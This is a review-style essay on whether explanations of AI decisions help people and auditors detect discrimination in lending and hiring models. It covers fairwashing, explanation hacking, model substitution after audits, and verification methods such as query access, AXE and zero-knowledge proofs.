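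The words also affected how often people overrode the AI. Overrides were 4.5 percentage points more likely with gendered words than with job-related ones, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article about the study. Among people who saw explanations, those who rated the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who rated it fairest. But suspicious participants were no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. All three groups chose correctly 57% to 59% of the time, and the AI alone was right about 8 of the 14 people, or 57%.

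Even so, the explanations changed how errors were split between women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 22% of the men. Explanations featuring gendered words cut this 19-point gap to about 10 points, while those featuring job-related words widened it.

The gap could have narrowed even if participants had not detected any of the AI's errors. All of those errors favoured men for the professor's job, so overriding the AI's recommendations at random would also narrow the gap. Participants who tossed a coin for every biography would, on average, have made equal errors about men and women. Schoeffer and colleagues likewise conclude that the gendered words shifted errors from one group to the other without helping people detect them.

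### Does a missing attribute reassure people?

Much of this could be because people look for a protected attribute in the explanation and, if they don't find one, conclude that the model is fair. This would be a mistake, because a model can discriminate through a proxy even when the explanation gives the protected attribute a score of zero.

Some people do reason this way. One participant in Dodge and colleagues' study, who saw the corrected model, wrote that "it is fair because it doesn't discriminate by race", and approved of its use of age and past convictions. The participant did not mention that past convictions might be a proxy for race.

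The experiments strongly support the first part of the mechanism. People gave lower ratings when an explanation showed that race, gender or gendered words had affected the prediction. There is less evidence that a missing attribute makes people more confident. If it did, explanations should have raised the perceived fairness of Goyal and colleagues' proxy model, but they made no significant difference. Schoeffer and colleagues did not ask the group without explanations about fairness, so we can't tell from the ratings whether job-related words reassured people or gendered words alarmed them.

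People who saw explanations showing job-related words corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes about men than people who saw no explanation, which suggests that the explanations reassured them somewhat. On present evidence, an explanation that omits protected attributes does not alarm people and may make them more willing to follow the model.

People may also give a model a low fairness rating because they dislike any use of gender or race, regardless of its effect in that model. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people became more willing to accept a sensitive input after learning that it made the model more accurate, or that removing it could harm disadvantaged groups.

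Goyal and colleagues' results suggest a partial remedy, which is to state next to each input how closely it is related to a protected attribute. Few people know which colleges admit only women, and even fewer know how length of employment differs between men and women. The company would need data on protected attributes to provide this information.

### Applicants' sense of fair treatment

Unlike the participants in these experiments, applicants are judging a decision about themselves. According to *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), earlier research found that people are more likely to consider a decision fair if they receive clear, individual reasons for it, whether a person or a machine made it. Such reasons also narrow the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions.

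There is good reason to explain decisions, but that doesn't mean applicants can detect discrimination from the explanations. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) cite a study in which perceived fairness depended mainly on whether the outcome was favourable. People tended to regard a negative result as unfair whatever the explanation. In another study they cite, explanations could raise perceived fairness even when the scenario had suggested the system was unfair.

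When a lender surveys its customers about fairness, their answers may therefore mostly reflect whether they got a loan and whether they appreciated receiving a reason. An applicant who lost points for being a woman might be satisfied with a clear letter that attributes the decision to her length of employment.

### Recruiters and bankers

In the largest study of professionals, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. This gives little support to the idea that professionals might do better than the public because they know which inputs matter for the job or loan.

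This evidence concerns human oversight, not the value of explanations. The result may also partly reflect inattention, because EU Policy Lab (2024), a European Commission unit, reported that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) later added that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it. That suggests correcting the model is worthwhile, even though its users also have biases.

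*Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) had 410 human resources managers in Germany compare a plain recruitment dashboard with versions that also showed important features, counterfactual explanations or a summary of the model's criteria. Managers' knowledge of AI influenced how helpful and trustworthy they found the explanations. But the experiment measured their understanding of the system, not whether they could find discrimination in it.

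In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya (2026) reports more encouraging results about recruiters, though not about explanations. On a real recruitment platform, recruiters who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's lists, and more deliberation led to fairer results. Choosing candidates is a different task from checking a recommendation, but if the same holds for checking, giving reviewers more time could help more than giving them another chart.

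The experiments that directly tested detection all recruited members of the public. A loan officer might recognise that an input has no bearing on repayment, but might not know that it is a proxy for race.

### A chart of the model's own bias

The explanations so far described individual predictions or the model's general logic, and left people to infer whether the model was biased. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) showed people the bias itself. They asked 48 people in the United States, balanced by race and sex, to grant or refuse parole to people with criminal records. Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart showing how much the AI favoured one racial group and which inputs contributed.

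For each participant, the researchers measured the gap between the shares of Black and white candidates refused, and the gap between the shares of men and women refused. The gaps were smallest with the chart, and Daish and colleagues conclude that it made decisions significantly fairer. But participants made far more decisions with the chart than without it, which by itself reduces the average gap. The last column of the table gives the gap that would result if everyone decided by tossing a coin.

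| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap by race (percentage points) | Average gap by sex (percentage points) | Gap from coin tosses (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 27 |
| With AI recommendation | 16 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 20 |
| With recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 14 |

Someone who judges only four Black and four white candidates can easily refuse three of one group and two of the other by chance, a gap of 25 percentage points. The researchers ignored the direction of each gap, so chance gaps in opposite directions did not cancel out. They report that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect in a simulation before the study, but the gaps expected from coin tosses fall almost exactly as the measured gaps do.

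The share of refusals that were correct also rose, from 45% to 63%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. This increase may also be an effect of small numbers. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so 60% accuracy means more than half of all refusals were correct even when people decided alone. The 45% figure probably comes from averaging over participants who refused very few candidates.

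The study also could not test whether people detect real bias, because there was none to find: the charts came from a random number generator and the recommendations were balanced across groups. The idea still deserves a better test, with equal numbers of decisions and a model that discriminates. The chart also needs to be easier to read, since participants correctly identified the amount of bias it showed 65% of the time and the direction 60% of the time.

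### What researchers claim for explanations

Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles to find out what researchers say explanations do for fairness. They sorted these statements into seven claims and collected objections to each.

| Claim: explanations help people to... | Main objections |
|---|---|
| Achieve fairness in general | Too vague to assess; a fully understandable model can still be unfair |
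| Report whether a model meets a fairness measure | A low score for a protected attribute does not imply equal outcomes |
| Find the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on assumptions about causes and about what counts as unfair |
| Reduce unfairness | Removing a model's use of a protected attribute can make outcomes worse for the group |
| Judge whether a model is fair | Explanations can mislead, and an audit of outcomes may not need them |
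| See a model as fairer | People can be persuaded that an unfair model is fair |
| Apply their own standards of fairness | There is little evidence that people then correct the right decisions |

Deck and colleagues criticise the first claim most strongly. They quote a well-known review that describes explainability as the capacity to "reach and guarantee fairness" but does not specify which kind of fairness or for whom. They also criticise articles that treat any use of a protected attribute as unfair without giving a moral reason, and articles that expect LIME or SHAP to equalise outcomes, which neither method was built to do.

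The survey is useful for identifying what a claim leaves out, but it doesn't measure how often each claim holds. Its database search ended in September 2022, before most of the experiments on proxies and final decisions. Three of its four authors also ran the experiment with professors and teachers, so the survey is not fully independent of the evidence against the last claim. But a separate group, Goyal and colleagues, also found that explanations alone did not lead to fairer decisions.

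Deck and colleagues argue that explanations should aim for appropriate perceptions of fairness, meaning that people consider a model fair only if it is. A company could test this by showing people explanations of two models, one that discriminates through a proxy and one that does not, and asking them to rate how fair each model is. If both models got the same ratings, the explanations would not be helping people detect the discrimination.

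## What an auditor can verify when the company chooses the explanation

Researchers chose the explanations in the experiments on perceived fairness, but in practice the company chooses them, along with the model, the explanation software and its settings. The company can use this freedom for fairwashing, which means making a discriminatory model look fair with a misleading or selectively chosen explanation. The choice matters even when nobody intends to deceive, because one decision can have several quite different explanations, each correct in its own terms.

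### Methods that disagree about one prediction

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) used four methods to explain a neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. A gradient-based method ranked family history highest, while SHAP ranked blood glucose highest. SHAP also counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while LIME counted it as evidence for diabetes.

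Such disagreement is common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, which found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that many people treat as interchangeable. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods put the inputs in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

Explanation methods can give different results because they measure different things. *GRANITE* (2026) traces these differences to how a method fills in unknown inputs and how it divides the joint effect of inputs that interact. For example, in the earlier model that approves everyone with Z = 1, the protected attribute scores 0 when the unknown inputs are filled in with independent draws and 0.2 when the draws are correlated.

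An auditor who can rerun the software can check whether a disagreement between two explanation methods is real. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same inputs, then that they fill in unknown inputs in the same way and use the same baseline, and then how far each result is from that of a longer, more exact run. A disagreement is real only if it survives these checks, none of which an applicant with only one letter can carry out.

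### Accurate models with different reasons

The company also chooses the model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP scores for people for whom all five models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between two models, the rank correlation was below 0.5. In 76.8%, the models' top three inputs differed by at least one.

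For people in the Adult income data who got the same predictions from XGBoost and a logistic regression, XGBoost's main inputs were marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor who looked at the top three inputs would have flagged the logistic regression for using sex, but not XGBoost.

Both explanations may be correct, because the models are different. XGBoost may well rely less on sex directly, but it can infer most people's sex from relationship values such as "husband". A lender could choose XGBoost because its explanations look better without saying anything false, so an auditor should ask which other models the lender considered and why it rejected them.

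Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the type of model, but the evidence for this is mixed. Scores from two tree-based models had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for a tree-based model and the logistic regression. But the logistic regression was also about three percentage points less accurate, and its scores came from a different SHAP program, which may fill in unknown inputs differently. Retraining XGBoost with new random seeds gave identical scores every time, but this is weak evidence because XGBoost makes no random choices at its default settings, so the retraining almost certainly produced the same model each time.

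### Searching for a convenient counterfactual

Counterfactual explanations give a company even more choice. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh note that a complex model may have thousands of counterfactuals for a single decision. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows that ten algorithms gave one refused credit applicant widely varying explanations. It also cites research on several datasets and models that found a company could feasibly include a particular feature in an explanation, or exclude it, by choosing between algorithms.

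Sullivan and Kasirzadeh use the term "explanation hacking" for a company's search through its counterfactuals for one that suits it. The company might choose one that hides bias, or give customers and regulators explanations that contradict each other. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this with p-hacking in the social sciences, where researchers switch variables or choose when to stop collecting data to get a statistically significant result.

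Explanation hacking resembles p-hacking but is harder to catch. Other researchers can expose a p-hacked finding by failing to replicate it, because such findings are often false. A selected counterfactual is true, so an auditor who checks the 65-year-old's advice against the bank's model will find that the advice is correct and learn nothing about how the model treats age.

A company can search among versions of SHAP, comparison groups and models as well as counterfactuals, so Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's view that the problem is unique to counterfactuals seems too narrow. In an earlier example, comparing women only with other women gave every woman a score of zero for sex.

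Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals. This helps, but the company still chooses which ones to give. Registering a method before seeing the data, as social scientists do to prevent p-hacking, is a stronger remedy. A lender could similarly register its model, explanation method, settings and list of fixed features before it decides any applications. An auditor could then rerun the method and check whether the results match the letters.

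Registration would not stop deliberate deception, because researchers have built discriminating models whose standard explanations look innocent.

### One explanation, and many

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a company that explains its decisions remotely to a nightclub bouncer, who can turn someone away for one reason and state another. They prove that a person who receives a single explanation from such a company cannot rule out that it hides a discriminatory reason.

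An auditor can check a company's explanation only by comparing it with other decisions. Suppose a lender refuses a woman who earns $28,000 and tells her that it requires an income of $30,000. Her case alone can't show whether the lender applies that rule or refuses women. If she finds that it lent to a man who earns $28,000, she knows the stated rule is false or incomplete.

A single explanation can still be strong evidence against the company that wrote it. If a lender admits that it counted age against someone, the admission is credible because the lender had an obvious reason to leave age out and no reason to make it up.

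Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many decisions and explanations a group of applicants would have to pool. They treat each explanation as a simple rule g that should match the model f within some region R around the applicant. Its error is the share of other people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

error = Pr( g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in R )

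The auditor wants to know what share of a company's explanations have an error above some tolerance. An explanation can be tested only on people it applies to, so the number of records needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the smallest share of the population that any one explanation applies to. If an explanation applies to one applicant in 10,000, the auditor would need about 200,000 records to find 20 people to test it on.

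Regions can be far smaller than that. For one artificial dataset with d inputs, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that a reasonably accurate linear explanation of certain cases can cover at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion.

The paper's conclusion that groups of users are never in a position to audit explanations is too strong for many refusal letters. The paper acknowledges that auditors can check anchors (ranges of input values) on data with few inputs, and its framework doesn't cover SHAP. A group can also refute a rule that supposedly has no exceptions, like the $30,000 requirement, with a single counterexample. But the result does show that finding no contradictions across many letters is weak evidence that the explanations are accurate.

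Accurate explanations can still mislead. For example, a rule about income may match every decision on similar cases without mentioning sex. Yadav and colleagues showed that explanations can reduce the number of queries an audit needs, but they assumed the explanations were truthful and left incorrect ones to later research.

### What records, outcomes and queries add

An auditor who has records of real decisions, including each person's group, can measure the disparity between groups and look for approvals that contradict the stated reasons. If the records also show who repaid, the auditor can test whether an input predicts repayment within each group, at least among people who got loans. Training data can show that past decisions were biased or that one group is barely represented, but not what the model learned from that data.

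Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because the answers to an auditor's queries are evidence about the system itself, while other material supports less definite conclusions. Queries also reveal no code or personal data, and an auditor can repeat the same test after the company rebuilds its model. Cen and Alur concede that queries cannot show what the developers intended. A claim under the revised Regulation B would therefore also need documents or testimony.

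One proposal is to treat an audit as a statistical test whose starting assumption matches the law's. If the law presumes that a lender complies, the auditor must find evidence that would be unlikely from a compliant lender. If the law presumes that the lender does not comply, the lender must produce evidence that it does. The auditor then works out how much data the test needs and can use that figure to justify requesting more than query access.

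### Testing whether an explanation is misleading

An auditor with several competing explanations could try to score them. Rawal and colleagues compared three ways of doing so in a 2025 paper. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues reported the same test again in January 2026 in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions.

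Their own measure, AXE, checks whether the inputs that an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's decisions:

1. Take the explanation's top inputs for one person.
2. Find the people in the dataset who are most similar on those inputs alone.
3. Predict the model's decision for the person from its decisions for these people.
4. Repeat for everyone, and count how often the prediction is right.

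The two older measures, PGI and PGU, alter inputs and record how much the model's output changes. An explanation scores well on PGI if altering the inputs it ranks highest changes the output a lot, and on PGU if altering the inputs it ranks as unimportant changes the output little.

The researchers used German credit data and two US criminal justice datasets, with ten models that based decisions on sex or race but caused SHAP or LIME to attribute those decisions to an irrelevant input. For each model, they wrote correct explanations that named the protected attribute and misleading ones that named an irrelevant input. A measure succeeded if the correct explanations scored higher on average than the misleading ones.

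| Measure | Models for which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| AXE | 10 of 10 |
| PGI | 7 of 10 |
| PGU | 3 of 10 |

AXE scored the correct explanations between 0.96 and 1.00, and the misleading ones between 0.68 and 0.77. Rawal and colleagues think the older measures failed because they work so much like SHAP and LIME that the same models mislead them. In a separate experiment in the 2025 paper, they found that PGI and PGU also gave good scores to randomly generated explanations.

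This is good evidence against relying on PGI or PGU to catch fairwashing. The evidence for AXE is more limited. AXE succeeded on all ten models, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about a quarter, and the models were closely related. Each used only the protected attribute to make decisions, so the attribute was a nearly perfect predictor of them. A real lender that discriminates would also use income and debt. Also, no one tried to build a model that would mislead AXE.

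AXE also measures how well an input predicts decisions, not whether the model uses it. In the example where Z matches A for 90% of people and the model uses only Z, naming Z as the explanation would score 1, but wrongly naming A would still score about 0.9. The two scores get closer as Z matches A more often. Like correlation-based SHAP, AXE therefore has trouble separating direct use of an input from use of a proxy.

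Its practical advantage is that it needs only the applicants' details and the model's decisions. An auditor could apply it to past records without querying the model, if the records are genuine and include the protected attribute.

### A close match does not prove honesty

Companies sometimes explain a complicated model with a simple one that imitates it, and report how often the two agree, which is called fidelity. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found that a simple model can have high fidelity while being much less unfair than the model it supposedly explains. The simple model also matched the complicated one for people outside the group used to build the explanation, and even matched other complicated models, so testing it on new cases would not reliably expose the deception.

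A lender might have 1,000 applicants, 100 of them Black, and refuse 50 of the Black applicants because of their race. A simple model that ignores race but otherwise makes the same decisions would agree with the lender in 950 cases, a fidelity of 95%, but in only half of the cases involving Black applicants. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* mentions low fidelity in particular subgroups as a possible way to detect fairwashing, and auditors should always ask for the figure by group. Equal fidelity across groups would still not prove that the explanation is honest, because a simple model can match the decisions by relying on a proxy that looks legitimate.

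Popoola and Sheppard regard fairwashing as a structural risk of every explanation computed after the decision. This seems right when the auditor cannot query the model.

### Changing the model after the audit

A company could also pass an audit with one model and then use another. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated in August how much worse the second model could be. They assume that the company must keep its decisions on the cases the auditor checked, but can change all the others. If the auditor checks B cases, the company can always increase the difference between the groups' approval rates by at least

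(N − B) / s

where s is the size of the larger group. N is the number of decisions that the company could reverse to widen the gap, which are refusals in the favoured group and approvals in the other.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the audited model approves 600 of each. N is then 400 refused men plus 600 approved women, or 1,000. Without an audit, the company could approve every man and refuse every woman, a gap of 100 percentage points. An audit of 200 cases reduces that possible gap only a little.

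| How the auditor picks the 200 cases | Gap the company can still create (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only cases the company would want to change | 80 |
| At random | About 90 |
| Equal numbers of men and women, with a gap in the sample within 5 points of the true gap | At least 89.5 |

The formula gives the best result any auditor could achieve. The last row uses a second formula, for auditors whose sample must also give a fair estimate of the original gap. That sample must include cases the company has no interest in changing, so it protects fewer of the cases the company would want to change.

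The result guarantees that no choice of 200 cases can prevent the manipulation, but it assumes an extreme opponent, a company that wants the largest possible gap even if it loses business and can use a model flexible enough to memorize every audited case. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to logistic regression or a neural network, the gaps it could create were smaller than the formula allows, and larger audits reduced them further. The bounds also cover only approval rates, not how far a company could disguise its reasons or how often real companies swap models.

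A regulator would notice an 80-point gap as soon as it saw the lender's actual decisions. A certificate covers only the cases the auditor checked, so auditors should keep monitoring decisions and test new cases without warning.

### Comparing the audit interface with another source

Even during the audit, the company could substitute a fairer model for the one its customers face, because regulators often rely on an interface that the company sets up for the audit. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who sees only this interface cannot detect the substitution if the interface's answers meet the fairness threshold. They cite research that found discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections.

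They propose comparing the interface with a source that the company does not control, such as what ordinary users see. The two sources rarely match perfectly. If the second source shows names but not sex, for example, the auditor has to guess sex from the name. The auditor therefore needs to know how many mismatches an honest company would produce. If the guess is right with probability p and the company alters a share γ of its answers, the mismatch rate is:

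γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

In an experiment on the Adult data, the guess was right 94.2% of the time. Over 127 comparisons, an honest company would produce about 7 mismatches, and one that altered a tenth of its answers would produce about 19. The auditor accuses the company only if there are more mismatches than chance would plausibly explain. With 127 comparisons out of 750 queries, the method detected manipulation 70% of the time.

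The method assumes that the second source shows the company's real behaviour. It also requires the auditor to measure p without the company's help. If the company persuaded the auditor that the guesses were wrong 15% of the time, 19 mismatches would look normal.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues judge manipulation separately from fairness. A company that discriminates openly through both sources would pass the manipulation test, and a fair company might fail it. The test compares only decisions, but an auditor could extend it to explanations by submitting the applications of people who have refusal letters and checking whether the interface gives the same decisions and reasons.

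### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography could tie an explanation to a particular model without revealing the model. *ExpProof* (2025) describes how a bank could do this for LIME. The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model's weights while keeping them secret. With each decision, it sends the customer the prediction, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without disclosing its secret inputs. The proof covers the model's predictions for the altered copies of the application that LIME uses, and shows that LIME's linear formula fits those predictions as well as it should.

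If the proof is valid, the bank cannot have invented the explanation or computed it from a different model. This assumes that every customer and auditor has the same commitment, and that the bank acts on the prediction without letting staff override it. The proof does not show that LIME describes the model well, that the bank chose reasonable settings, or that the model is fair. A discriminatory model with an innocent-looking LIME explanation would pass as long as the bank computed that explanation correctly.

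*ZKBoost* (2026) applies the same idea to training. A company can prove that it produced an XGBoost model by running a stated training procedure on a dataset it has committed to, without revealing the model or the dataset. This would rule out a model altered by hand after training. But the proof doesn't show that the records in the dataset are genuine, complete or free of past discrimination.

These proofs would be most useful alongside queries. If every answer to the auditor and every real decision came with a proof tied to the same commitment, the company could not connect the audit interface to a different model or swap models afterwards. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that current regulation does not provide for such proofs, so for now an auditor is more likely to get a second source of data.

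### Which access supports which conclusion

The table ranks the kinds of access from strongest to weakest.

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed model, its training data, and records of decisions and repayment | Direct use, reliance on proxies, fixed predictions, and whether a less harmful model was available | Why the company chose its inputs |
| Queries, with independent evidence that customers face the same model | Direct use, and whether a stated reason affected the decision | Whether a proxy predicts repayment within each group |
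| Queries through the company's own interface | The same, but only for the model behind the interface | Whether customers face that model |
| Real decisions with group membership and repayment | Group disparity, and whether an input predicts repayment within each group | Which inputs the model used |
| Real decisions with group membership | Group disparity | Its cause and any justification |
| Many explanations with the decisions they explain | Contradictions, and different reasons for similar people | Whether consistent reasons are true |
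| One explanation | What the company admits | Whatever the company left out |

Which evidence is most useful depends on the legal question. In a disparate-impact case, real decisions are more useful than queries, because invented applicants cannot show how a policy affects the people who actually apply. A few well-chosen queries are more useful than thousands of explanation letters for detecting direct use of a protected attribute. A regulator that can demand only limited evidence should therefore ask for query access and a random sample of real decisions. It can also use the sample to check that the query interface gives access to the real system.
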